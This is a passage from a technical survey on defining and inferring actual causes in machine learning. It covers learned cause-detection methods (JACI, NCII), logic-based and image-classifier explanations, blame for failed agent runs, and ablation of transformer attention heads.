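A robot learning to push blocks can't use the exhaustive search for functional actual causes, because it only has recordings of where things were and what happened next. Chuck and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference (JACI), which trains neural networks on such recordings to identify the cause in any state.

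### Two networks and a trade-off

The first network, $h$, takes a state $s$ and outputs a mask $b$. The mask has one entry for each variable, 1 if the variable is part of the cause and 0 if it isn't. The second network, $f$, predicts the outcome $y$ without seeing the variables marked 0. Given $N$ recorded states and their outcomes, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|b^{(i)}| + \beta\,\big\|f(s^{(i)}, b^{(i)}) - y^{(i)}\big\|\Big), \qquad b^{(i)} = h(s^{(i)}).$$

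Here $|b|$ is the number of visible variables, the second term is the prediction error, and $\beta$ is the weight of the error relative to the number of visible variables.

Each training step first adjusts $f$ to predict better with the current masks, then adjusts $h$ to lower the whole sum. The learning rate for $h$ starts at a tenth of the rate for $f$. If $h$ learns too fast, it may get stuck on showing every variable or none.

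JACI replaces FAC's cost with the number of visible variables. Since $h$ gives each state exactly one mask, states with the same mask form a region, and the regions don't have to be listed. But the sum covers recorded states rather than all possible ones, so JACI weights states by how often they occur, which the definition itself doesn't do.

The prediction error takes the place of invariance. The predictor $f$ receives only the mask and the visible values, so it makes the same prediction for any two states that agree on both. If all its predictions are correct, those states have the same outcome, as an invariant preimage requires.

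No term in the sum represents necessity. Chuck and colleagues only encourage it through the design of $h$, which computes each entry of the mask by applying the same small network to that variable's value and a summary of the whole state. This makes the entry likely to depend on the variable's value, but doesn't check whether the outcome depends on it. They chose not to test alternative values during training because an imperfect model's predictions for invented states would make the training unstable. JACI also has no witness set, but this matters less here because they apply it to single steps from one moment to the next, where preemption doesn't arise.

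They also found that a fixed $\beta$ often didn't work, and replaced it with

$$\beta = \hat\beta\, e^{-\|f(s, b) - y\|},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is between 1 and 10. Their reasoning is that when predictions are bad, $f$ probably needs more information, so the pressure to hide variables should ease. As printed, however, the formula does the opposite, because $\beta$ multiplies the error. With $\hat\beta = 5$, an error of 0.1 adds 0.45 to the sum, while an error of 5 adds only 0.17. The reasoning makes sense if the weight applies to the length of the mask. Their list of settings does call it a "lasso rate", and a lasso is a penalty that encourages a model to use fewer variables, so the printed objective may simply have the weight in the wrong place.

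### The 2024 experiments

Most of the tests use an artificial environment called Random Vectors, in which each variable is usually a list of four numbers between -1 and 1. In the simplest version, the outcome depends on a passive variable $p$ and sometimes also on an active variable $x$. Leaving out some scaling factors,

$$y = \begin{cases} Ax + Bp & \text{if } D[x, p] > \tau \\ Cp & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

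where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are fixed matrices and $\tau$ is a threshold. The condition works like a gate. When it is open, $x$ enters the equation and counts as a cause. When it is closed, $x$ doesn't count.

Chuck and colleagues generated 100,000 states for each version and used 90,000 of them for training. They also tested JACI on a two-dimensional block-pushing task and on Mini-Breakout, a game in which a ball bounces off a paddle and hits bricks. In both environments, the simulator records which objects interact.

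They compared JACI with three simpler methods, each of which trains a network to predict the outcome from all the variables:

- The gradient method counts a variable as a cause if a tiny change in it would change the prediction enough.
- The attention method counts it as a cause if the network gives it enough weight when making the prediction.
- The counterfactual method replaces its value with random ones and checks how much the prediction changes.

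In each case, a threshold defines "enough." The table gives each method's percentage of wrong answers with the threshold that worked best.

| Environment | JACI | Gradient | Attention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Two separate causes | 2.6 | 27 | 50 | 42 |
| Three separate causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Three causes behind one gate | 2.0 | 17 | 50 | 44 |
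| Chain of two causes | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| One cause, 20 numbers per variable | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| One cause, gate rarely open | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 2D pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Mini-Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

In most Random Vectors versions, the attention and counterfactual methods hardly beat guessing, since always giving the same answer would be wrong about half the time. They seem to do better when the gate is rarely open (in less than 10% of states), but only about as well as always answering "not a cause". The gradient method is nearly as good as JACI for one cause with 20 numbers per variable, but it gets much worse with several separate causes because one threshold has to fit all of them.

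JACI's result for the chain varies a lot (9.3% ± 7.6), and Chuck and colleagues couldn't explain why it is worse than the others. They had expected JACI to name the first variable in the chain instead of the second in some states, but this didn't happen. The chain also has no passive variable, but leaving out the passive variable tended to improve results elsewhere.

### What counts as a correct answer

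The correct answers in Random Vectors follow the functional notion of a cause. When the gate is closed, some other value of $x$ would nearly always have opened it and changed the outcome, so $x$ is a but-for cause. Halpern's 2015 definition, applied perfectly, would therefore name $x$ in nearly every state, and that answer would be counted as wrong whenever the gate was closed, about half the time.

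The counterfactual method's 42% error therefore doesn't show that it is bad at finding counterfactual causes, though it may be. Chuck and colleagues note that networks trained on observed states often predict poorly for invented ones, and that some invented states in Mini-Breakout are impossible. Scoring the same answers against the but-for test would show how much of the error comes from these problems and how much from the difference between the two definitions. The gradient method is at less of a disadvantage, because a tiny change in $x$ rarely opens a closed gate.

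The error rates for 2D pushing and Mini-Breakout also don't apply to ordinary play. Objects interact in fewer than 10% of the pushing states and fewer than 1% of the Mini-Breakout states, so Chuck and colleagues resampled the test states until about half contained an interaction. If JACI's 3.6% error rate in Mini-Breakout is the same with and without an interaction, then in 10,000 ordinary states with 100 interactions, it would find about 96 of them and report about 356 that didn't happen. About four in five of its reports would be false.

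JACI's worst result, 13% in 2D pushing, may come partly from the missing necessity condition. If an obstacle stops the block completely, the block stays where it was, as if nothing had touched it. The correct answer includes the obstacle, but $f$ can predict the outcome perfectly from the block's position alone, so adding the obstacle to the mask only increases the sum. Chuck and colleagues mention this similarity as a difficulty of the environment, but training $h$ better wouldn't overcome it, because the objective favors leaving the obstacle out.

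### Masks that give away the answer

Another problem is that training the two networks together allows $h$ to encode the outcome in its choice of variables, because $f$'s input shows which ones $h$ has hidden.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, an earlier method that also trains a mask and a predictor together. In the experiment, L2X explained the classification of handwritten digits by selecting a single pixel from each image. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, although one pixel contains very little information about a digit. L2X had identified the digit from the whole image and then encoded it in the pixel's position. A predictor that hadn't learned this code was right only 11.4% of the time on the same pixels, close to chance for ten digits.

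They prove that the training objective rewards this. If the inputs determine the class, and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution never shows more than one feature. They also prove that the best solution leaves out features that only determine which other features matter. For example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. A mask that shows only the scan already reveals that the troponin level was abnormal, so it can leave out the blood test.

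JACI's objective has the same form. The gate in Random Vectors plays the same role as the troponin test, since the value of $x$ helps determine whether $x$ matters. When the gate is closed, the correct mask hides $x$. But $p$ alone doesn't determine whether the gate is open, so $f$ has to infer that it is closed from the fact that $x$ is hidden. JACI can therefore give the answer counted as correct only if the mask itself carries information.

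The same is true of the solution that Chuck and colleagues endorse on the mover grid. When the mover is at 0, $f$ relies on the obstacle being hidden to predict that the mover will advance, because the obstacle is hidden only when it isn't in the way. FAC allows this by design, since invariance compares only states in the same region.

But FAC also allows much more, including masks that encode the output. In both of its solutions for XOR, the mask's choice of which input to show already determines the output, so $f$ could ignore the values of both inputs. The solution with a cost of 12 on the mover grid also relies on this kind of encoding.

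Without a necessity condition, JACI's objective allows even shorter masks. For XOR, $h$ could hide both inputs when the output is 0 and show one when it is 1, for a total of 2 instead of 4. On the mover grid, the minimum with perfect predictions is 9. For example, $h$ could hide both objects in the three states where the mover ends at 4. Chuck and colleagues used alpha-0-sufficiency to prevent such solutions in their exhaustive search, but JACI has no equivalent.

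This matters more for some problems than others. One active and one passive variable allow only four masks, which can't encode an outcome made up of four continuous numbers. JACI's low error rates also suggest that it didn't rely on a misleading code in those tests. The risk is much greater for an image classifier, where a mask over hundreds of pixels only has to encode one of a few classes.

During training, JACI's $h$ outputs a mask entry between 0 and 1 for each variable, so that $f$'s errors can be used to train $h$. A random draw with that probability decides whether $f$ receives the variable. If it does, JACI multiplies the variable's internal representation by the entry. This gives $h$ more room for a code, because $f$ may be able to extract information from the entry's exact size. With the reported threshold of 0.99, a variable with an entry of 0.95 would not count as a cause, even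 though $f$ received it in 95% of the draws.

Jethani and colleagues address this by training the predictor on random masks, which show each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the input, so the predictor can't learn a code. On the digits, their method reached 93.8% accuracy, and 86.7% when they checked it with a separate predictor. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays and gave this method an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

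With this remedy, JACI would give the endorsed answer without a code in the row of the mover grid where the mover is at 0, provided that the mask shows the mover. The mover ends at 1 for two of the three obstacle positions, so predicting 1 minimizes the average error when the obstacle is hidden. That prediction is correct if the obstacle is out of the way, so showing the obstacle would not improve it. If the obstacle blocks the mover, the prediction is wrong, and showing the obstacle is worthwhile as long as $\beta$ is above 1.

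The remedy works here because the obstacle is usually out of the way. In most versions of Random Vectors, however, the gate is open about half the time, so $f$ has no guess that is usually right when $x$ is hidden. $h$ would have to show $x$ in many states where the gate is closed, and the test would count these as errors. The remedy therefore tends to favor functional causes only where interactions are rare.

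### Removing objects

*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 follow-up with the same first author as the JACI paper, replaces the trade-off with a direct test. An object $i$ interacts with an object $j$ if removing $i$ would change the probability of what happened to $j$:

$$p(s'_j \mid s) \neq p(s'_j \mid s \text{ without } i).$$

The algorithm, Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII), first trains a predictor on recordings in which different objects are absent. Hiding an object from the predictor then represents its absence, a situation covered in training. NCII compares the log-probability of the observed outcome with and without the object, and reports an interaction if the difference exceeds a threshold. It then trains a second network to reproduce the results of this test and retrains the predictor using that network's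 masks. These masks again depend on the state, but the second network's training doesn't reward short or helpful masks, so there is little pressure for a code to develop.

This test handles the case of the blocked block correctly, because the block would have moved without the obstacle. But NCII removes only one object at a time. If two obstacles are each enough to stop the block, it still doesn't move when either one is removed, so NCII would miss both.

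The researchers could not remove objects from the robotics environments, so they simulated removal. If an object moved as expected from its own previous state, they assumed that nothing had affected it and trained the predictor with some of the other objects hidden. This assumption could be wrong for the blocked block, which behaves just like one that nothing has touched.

They also retested JACI. The table gives error rates in percent for the better of NCII's two main versions, again with interactions making up half of the test set:

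| Environment | NCII | JACI |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, one cause | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Random vectors, six causes | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| Colliding shapes, two objects | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Colliding shapes, six objects | 7.4 | 30.6 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 |

NCII is clearly better than JACI with colliding shapes and in the kitchen, and about level with it for six causes and for the robot arm pushing a block. With six causes, both methods are wrong about a quarter of the time, while a transformer version of NCII had an error of 41.3%. Hiding an object in one layer of a transformer doesn't stop information about it from spreading in later layers.

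In the physical environments, contact between objects counts as the correct answer, which suits a test based on removing objects. The researchers also tested whether knowing the interactions helps an agent learn. Agents can learn from failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as the goal, but in block pushing this rewards many attempts in which the block never moved. The researchers therefore kept only attempts in which a chain of interactions led from the agent's actions to the block. This made learning up to four times as efficient, and the interactions that NCII inferred worked about as well as actual contacts. The result supports the 2024 argument by Chuck and colleagues that agents need a narrower list of causes, although it uses null causes rather than functional ones.

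### Other approaches

*SPARTAN* (2024) describes a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Like JACI, it balances accuracy against the number of connections, here by penalizing attention between objects. The goal is to learn which objects affect each other in a particular scene, but the method doesn't start from a definition of actual cause.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) starts from Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition of actual cause. Its method turns the search for causes into logical constraints for a solver, and it found causes of safety violations in two standard control tasks and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The method doesn't yet cover systems that the agent can only partly observe, which would include many robots.

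*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (September 2026) infers a hidden cause made up of several events in a certain order. In a simulated genetic therapy task, the cause was a sequence of four visits by the agent to three locations. All 50 training runs recovered the exact rule, including that visits to a fourth location, added as a distraction, had no effect. This is a general cause, since the same rule applies to every attempt. To find the actual cause in one attempt, we would still have to determine which of the agent's visits completed the sequence.

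## Explaining a classifier's output or an agent's failure

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic use two definitions of a minimal explanation, and neither mentions causes. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of input features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose values can be altered to change the output while all the others keep their actual values. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "Why not?"

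Let $\kappa$ be the classifier, $v$ the actual input and $c$ the actual output. A set $S$ of features guarantees the output if

$$\kappa(x) = c \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ on } S,$$

and a set $T$ can change the output if

$$\kappa(x) \neq c \quad \text{for some input } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ outside } T.$$

"Minimal" again means that we can't remove a feature from the set. A different explanation may still have fewer features.

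Both conditions have counterparts among the definitions of actual cause, at least if we treat the features as independent variables. A set of features that guarantees the output is directly sufficient for it, and a set that can change the output passes the but-for test jointly. The contrastive explanations are therefore the same as the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. Chockler and Halpern (2024) prove one direction of this equivalence in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, as a step in a longer proof. They show that, with independent inputs, a smallest set of changes that flips the output is a cause with an empty witness set.

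### A loan with two routes to approval

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has an income and good credit, or has a guarantor:

$$L = (I \wedge C) \vee G.$$

The applicant has all three and gets the loan. The approval has two abductive explanations, since the guarantor alone is enough for approval and so are the income and the credit together. It also has two contrastive explanations, the guarantor with the income and the guarantor with the credit. Losing both features in either pair would have led to a rejection, but losing any single feature would not.

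Each list determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the loan example, the guarantor is in both contrastive pairs, so it forms a minimal hitting set by itself. The other minimal hitting set consists of the income, which is in one pair, and the credit, which is in the other.

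They derive this from a result about fault diagnosis that Reiter published in the 1980s, but it can also be shown directly. Suppose $S$ guarantees the output. If some contrastive explanation had no feature in common with $S$, we could change the output without changing $S$, which contradicts the guarantee. So $S$ hits every contrastive explanation. Now suppose $S$ doesn't guarantee the output. Then changing features outside $S$ can change the output, and some of those features form a contrastive explanation that $S$ misses. The sets that guarantee the output are therefore the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, so the minimal ones are also the same. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can then compute all those of the other without querying the classifier again.

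Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the approval has two causes, which are the two contrastive pairs. FAC gives one of the same two pairs. To check this, we divide the eight possible applicants into regions. For seven of them, changing a single feature can change the decision, so the cause needs only one variable. The applicant with all three features is the exception and needs two. The lowest possible total cost is therefore

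$$7 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 9.$$

We can reach a total of 9 by naming the guarantor in six states, the income in the state with an income and good credit but no guarantor, and one of the two pairs in the state with all three. Sixteen divisions tie at this total. In half of them, the cause of this approval is the guarantor and the income, and in the other half it is the guarantor and the credit. Alpha-0-sufficiency can't break the tie, because the income and the credit play the same role in the rule. An applicant who received one FAC solution would therefore hear that either the income or the credit had nothing to do with the approval.

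None of these definitions returns the abductive explanations. That matters if the applicant wants to know what keeps the loan safe, because "you have a guarantor" answers that question and neither pair does. The degree of responsibility doesn't help either, because it is 1/2 for each of the three features, even though the guarantor alone was enough and the income alone wasn't.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same formula with a different input. In our bank example, that input corresponds to an applicant with an income but poor credit and no guarantor, whom the bank rejects. The contrastive explanations are now single features, the poor credit and the missing guarantor, and each is an ordinary but-for cause of the rejection. The only abductive explanation contains both features.

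### Remote alternatives in both kinds of explanation

A feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Both kinds therefore include features that matter only in remote cases. In the chatbot example, the engineer's action is a contrastive explanation of the output, because crashing the bot would have changed the output. The only abductive explanation includes both the user's number and the engineer's action, because the number alone doesn't guarantee the output if a crash is possible.

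FAC differs from the logical definitions here because it can tolerate such a rare exception. It gives the same pair only if $\alpha_0$ is too low to allow the exception.

Contrastive explanations also don't specify which new values would have changed the output. Someone who learns that the engineer's action is a contrastive explanation still doesn't know which of the other 999 actions would have done so. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues proposes *conjunctive counterfactual explanations*, which specify both the new values and the features that must stay the same. For the rejected applicant, one such explanation is "good credit, as long as you keep your income". Meeting those conditions guarantees approval with or without a guarantor.

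To find one, their method takes a contrastive explanation and an input that shows the change, then computes an abductive explanation of the new output. For the rejected applicant, the new input has an income and good credit, which together guarantee the approval. The credit changed, and the income has to stay. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, the researchers found the method efficient enough for practical use. Its explanations generally needed no more changes than those of popular tools that return a single alternative input with no guarantee for its neighbors.

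### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl distinguish causes from explanations. Their definition of a cause assumes that we know all the relevant facts. An explanation is for someone who doesn't, and it should give them a fact that would be a cause whatever the other unknown facts turn out to be. In their example, someone asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. If the person already knows that he worked with asbestos for years, mentioning it doesn't explain his cancer, but describing how asbestos fibers lead to cancer might.

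Let $K$ be the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. If the listener knows the causal model, then $X = x$ is an explanation of an outcome relative to $K$ if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every context in $K$.
2. In every context in $K$ where $X = x$ is true, it is a cause of the outcome, possibly with unnecessary parts.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets the second condition.
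4. $X = x$ is true in some contexts in $K$ and false in others.

The fourth condition excludes what the listener already knows. The second can make an explanation larger than any single cause. If a forest burns only when two arsonists both drop matches, each match is a cause of the fire. But if the listener also considers other origins possible, such as lightning, the explanation has to name both arsonists, because naming only one would leave the listener asking who the other was.

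Halpern and Pearl allow other definitions of cause in the second condition, and the loan results below use their 2005 version. Suppose the listener knows the bank's rule and that the loan was approved, but nothing about the applicant. The applicant could then be any of five kinds. The guarantor is an explanation, because a guarantor is a cause of the approval in every context that includes one. The income alone is not, because the applicant might have had an income, poor credit and a guarantor, and then the income would not be a cause of the approval. The income and the credit together are an explanation. So this listener gets the two abductive explanations, even though this definition of explanation is based on causes.

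A listener who already knows about the income gets a shorter explanation, either the credit alone or the guarantor alone. No explanation exists for a listener who knows everything about the applicant, because no fact can meet the fourth condition.

Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations, which may fail in some contexts. The *goodness* of a partial explanation is the probability that it doesn't fail, given that it is true. If the listener in the loan example considers all five kinds of applicant equally likely, the income is a partial explanation with a goodness of 2/3, because it is a cause for two of the three kinds that have an income.

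Halpern's revised definition, from 2016, requires an explanation to guarantee the outcome in every context in $K$. Some part of the explanation must also be part of a cause in each context where the explanation and the outcome are both true. Chockler and Halpern prove that a minimal set that meets the first condition also meets the second if the inputs are independent, the contexts cover all their settings and some setting changes the output. This follows from half of the duality, because a set that guarantees the output overlaps every set that can change it. So if $K$ contains every possible input, Halpern's explanations of a classifier's output are its abductive explanations.

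They also show that the link can fail when inputs depend on each other. Their example has the same structure as the gang execution, where the member's shot guarantees the death but isn't part of any cause under the 2015 definition.

### Pixels that are enough

For images, a guarantee over every possible input is far too strict, because it must hold for every way of filling in the rest of the picture. It is also hard to compute. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, note that efficient methods for logical explanations need assumptions that image classifiers don't satisfy. One is monotonicity, which means that raising a feature's value never lowers the classifier's output.

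*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool that uses a much weaker test. Its causal model has one variable per pixel, set to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking color covers it. The outcome is 1 if the classifier gives the same class as for the full image. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce this class when all other pixels are masked. Finding an exact explanation would take too long, so ReX approximates one by running the classifier on partly masked images, using only its outputs.

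This explanation of the full image also gives a cause of a different event, the classifier's failure to recognize a completely masked image. The explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose unmasking would make the classifier recognize the class, so under Halpern's 2015 definition, the masking of those pixels is a cause of the failure. To find a cause of the original classification, we have to start from the full image and look for a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class. Kelly and Chockler call such a set a necessary explanation.

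They tested their definitions on three classifiers and three standard image datasets. One photo shows how weak the masking test is. The classifier ResNet50 labeled the whole photo "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and it gave the same label when all but a small set of pixels was masked. But when the researchers uncovered a few more pixels (10 or 20, since the paper gives both numbers), the label changed to "adolescent newt".

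Kelly and Chockler say they prove that causal explanations in their setting are equivalent to abductive ones. This equivalence can't hold for explanations tested only against a fully masked background, because an abductive explanation would still have worked with the extra pixels present. It requires testing against all the relevant backgrounds, and they do define a version in which the explanation must work for several.

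They also look for *complete* explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. The class survives if we keep only these pixels and changes if we mask only these. For the ladybug, masking them gave "leaf beetle". Another photo shows how different a sufficient set and a complete one can be:

| Visible part of the photo | Confidence in "washbasin" |
|---|---|
| Whole photo | 0.60 |
| Sufficient set | 0.04 |
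| Complete set | 0.757 |

The sufficient set was very small. With only those pixels, "washbasin" was still the most likely class, but its confidence was low. A user who saw them might think they explained a confident classification. The complete set gave a higher confidence than the whole photo, so some of the remaining pixels counted against the answer. Matching the original confidence of 0.60 required 82% of the image. Computing all these sets took about 6 seconds per image on average with ResNet50.

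### Several sufficient regions

An image often has more than one sufficient region. Suppose a photo contains two ladybugs, each covering three patches, and the classifier outputs "ladybug" if all three patches of either one are visible. There are two sufficient explanations, one for each insect. To change the class, we have to mask at least one patch of each, so there are $3 \times 3 = 9$ minimal ways to do it. Each is a joint cause under the 2015 definition. The same nine tie under FAC, which returns one of them. A person would probably find either whole insect a better explanation than one patch from each.

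*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) introduces MultEX, a tool that searches for several sufficient explanations of the same image. In tests on standard image sets, it consistently found more explanations than SAG, an earlier tool. MultEX also explains only the class that the classifier ranks as most likely, which SAG doesn't always do.

No tool can list all the explanations in the worst case, because the paper shows that their number can grow exponentially. For example, if a classifier recognizes an animal whenever any 10 of 20 regions are visible, there are

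$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

minimal sufficient sets. This is the same problem as the 462 causes of a unanimous vote. The sets are all equally good, and which one a user sees depends on where the search started.

### The decisive error in an agent's run

When a language-model agent fails at a task, its developers want to know which step to blame. Under one rule, it is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test on each step, with the earliest chosen if several pass. The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, uses this idea for groups of cooperating agents, where the task is to identify both the responsible agent and the step at which it erred.

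The tie-break works well when one error leads to another. Suppose an agent booking a flight misreads the date at step 2 and so books a seat for the wrong day at step 5. Correcting either step would have led to a correct booking, and the tie-break selects step 2, where the error began.

Now suppose that the agent misreads the date at step 2 and independently confuses two airports at step 5. Either error makes the ticket useless. If we correct the date, the flight still leaves from the wrong airport, and if we correct the airport, it still leaves on the wrong day. No step passes the but-for test, so the run has no decisive error and the tie-break has nothing to choose from. An annotator who must name one step will have to break the rule. With $E_2$ and $E_5$ for the two errors and $F$ for the failure, the equation is

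$$F = E_2 \vee E_5,$$

which is overdetermination. Halpern's 2015 definition and FAC both name the two errors together, which is also the list of what the developers need to fix.

The table compares the rule with these definitions for five ways errors at steps 2 and 5 can combine. The verdicts follow from the definitions, with each error represented by a yes-or-no variable.

| How the errors combine | Earliest-step rule | Halpern, 2015 | FAC |
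|---|---|---|---|
| Either is fatal alone | No answer | Both jointly | Both jointly |
| Only the two together are fatal | Step 2 | Each separately | Step 2 or step 5 (tied) |
| Step 2 leads to step 5, which is fatal | Step 2 | Each separately | Step 2 or step 5 (tied) |
| Step 2 is fatal and also leads to a fatal step 5 | Step 2 | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Step 2 is fatal, and step 5 would have been fatal without it | No answer | Step 2 | Step 2 |

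The last row is a case of preemption. Suppose the agent misreads the date at step 2. If it had read the date correctly, it would have found the flight full and booked a train to the wrong city, so correcting step 2 replaces one failure with another. Step 2 is still a cause under Halpern's definition and FAC, because we may hold fixed the fact that the agent didn't book a train.

When the two errors are fatal only in combination, the rule selects just one of them. For example, the agent might misread a date at step 2 and then fail to catch the mistake in a final check at step 5. The rule selects the misreading, however careless the check was. Correcting either step would make this run succeed, but developers who want a reliable agent would probably start with the check, since a better one would also catch other mistakes.

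All three methods have a similar gap in the fourth row. If the agent copies the wrong date into a second booking system without checking it, the second booking would ruin the trip even if the first were right. None of their explanations includes the second booking, because correcting step 2 removes both errors.

For runs with several fatal errors, a natural extension is to look for minimal sets of steps whose joint correction leads to success. These sets are contrastive explanations of the failure. The number of candidate sets grows quickly with their size. A run with 20 steps has 20 single steps to test, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Each test requires rerunning the agent from the corrected step, and repeated reruns may have different results because language models' outputs are partly random. If the agent succeeds in half of the reruns after a correction, a single rerun is very weak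 evidence about whether that step was decisive.

The rule also depends heavily on what counts as a correction. In the flight example, the plan the agent writes at step 1 contains no mistakes, but the run would have succeeded if the agent had added "compare the date and both airports with the user's message before paying". If any replacement counts as a correction, step 1 is decisive here and in many other failed runs, because a good enough first step can prevent almost any later mistake. This is the problem of the engineer who could have crashed the chatbot, and the preference for the earliest step makes it worse. To avoid it, we have to consider only steps that were wrong by some standard, and neither the log nor the equations contain one. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds would be one way to state such a standard.

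Chuck and colleagues suggest using actual causes to explain what an agent did, including failures such as a crash or an injury to a person. They expect JACI to keep such explanations short, but they report no tests on failed runs. FAC excludes rare possibilities, which would probably remove the perfect plan at step 1, since few possible plans contain the right warning. The same exclusion could mean that an agent that ignored a safety instruction doesn't count as a cause, just as the engineer who neglects a duty to crash the bot doesn't.

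## Explaining behaviour by a neural network's internal parts

We can also apply these definitions inside a network to ask which of its parts produced an output. Most of this research is on transformers, the networks used in today's language models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total. The network turns the final total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The higher the logit, the more likely the token.

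*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a neural network as a structural causal model. The prompt is the context, the outputs of the internal parts are the variables, and the network's computations are the equations. Unlike in most causal models of the outside world, we know these equations exactly and can override any of them as often as we like. But the network is enormous, and most of its internal quantities have no obvious meaning.

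### Choosing a replacement value

Overriding a component's output is an intervention. Researchers call it ablation if the aim is to remove the component's contribution, and activation patching if they insert the component's output from another prompt. In both cases they have to choose a replacement value, commonly zero, the component's average output over a set of prompts, or its output on one other prompt.

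Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that leave out the final name. In one example, Mary and John visit a store and John hands a drink to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Replacing heads' outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average output. The researchers therefore replaced the outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which the model uses to rule out John.

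Halpern's 2015 definition requires only that some alternative value would have changed the outcome. An attention head passes this test too easily, because if its output can be any list of numbers, some list will almost certainly change the network's answer. Researchers instead compare the head's actual output with one or a few replacements, and whether they count the head as a cause depends on which replacements they choose.

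Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how much a replacement changes. They tested language models on judging whether a statement is true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. Suppose a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ with $v$ then gives a "dose" of

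$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of -1 gives the neuron its partner's value. If the neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, setting it to 5 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives

$$\lambda(0) = \frac{2(5 - 0)}{4 - 6} = -5.$$

Zero ablation here reverses the neuron's signal and makes it five times as strong, rather than removing it. If the two values had been 4 and 0, zero ablation would have given a dose of -1.

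### A backup made of two heads

Suppose head $A$ adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, and head $B$ adds 3 only when $A$ is silent:

$$A = 3, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if } A = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Y = A + B.$$

McGrath and colleagues use the same structure as their toy model of self-repair. In the actual run, $A$ writes 3, $B$ writes 0 and $Y$ is 3. If we remove $A$ by setting it to 0, $B$ writes 3 and $Y$ is still 3, as if $A$ had done nothing. But if we remove $A$ while freezing $B$ at its actual value of 0, $Y$ falls to 0.

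The frozen head is a witness set, and this is a case of preemption, like the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Let the outcome be that $Y$ is at least 3. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, $A$'s output is a cause because the outcome depends on it when we hold $B$ fixed. $B$'s inactivity is not a cause, because $Y$ would have been even higher if $B$ had also output 3.

In interpretability research, the *total effect* of a change is its effect when everything downstream can react, and the *direct effect* is its effect when all the other components keep their actual values. Removing $A$ has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of -3. The total effect corresponds to the but-for test, and the direct effect to a test with the largest possible witness set. Halpern's definition also allows every witness set in between.

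The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose $A$ writes 2 on average over other prompts. If we replace its output with this average, $B$ stays inactive because $A$ is still active, and $Y$ falls to 2. Mean ablation therefore shows that $A$ matters, while zero ablation doesn't.

### Backups in real language models

Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, and called them name movers. They found them using the test with $B$ frozen, changing one head at a time and preventing the change from reaching the output through any other head.

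They then removed all three name movers at once. The logit for "Mary" had exceeded the logit for "John" by 3.56 on average, and this lead shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". They guessed that the backups came from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

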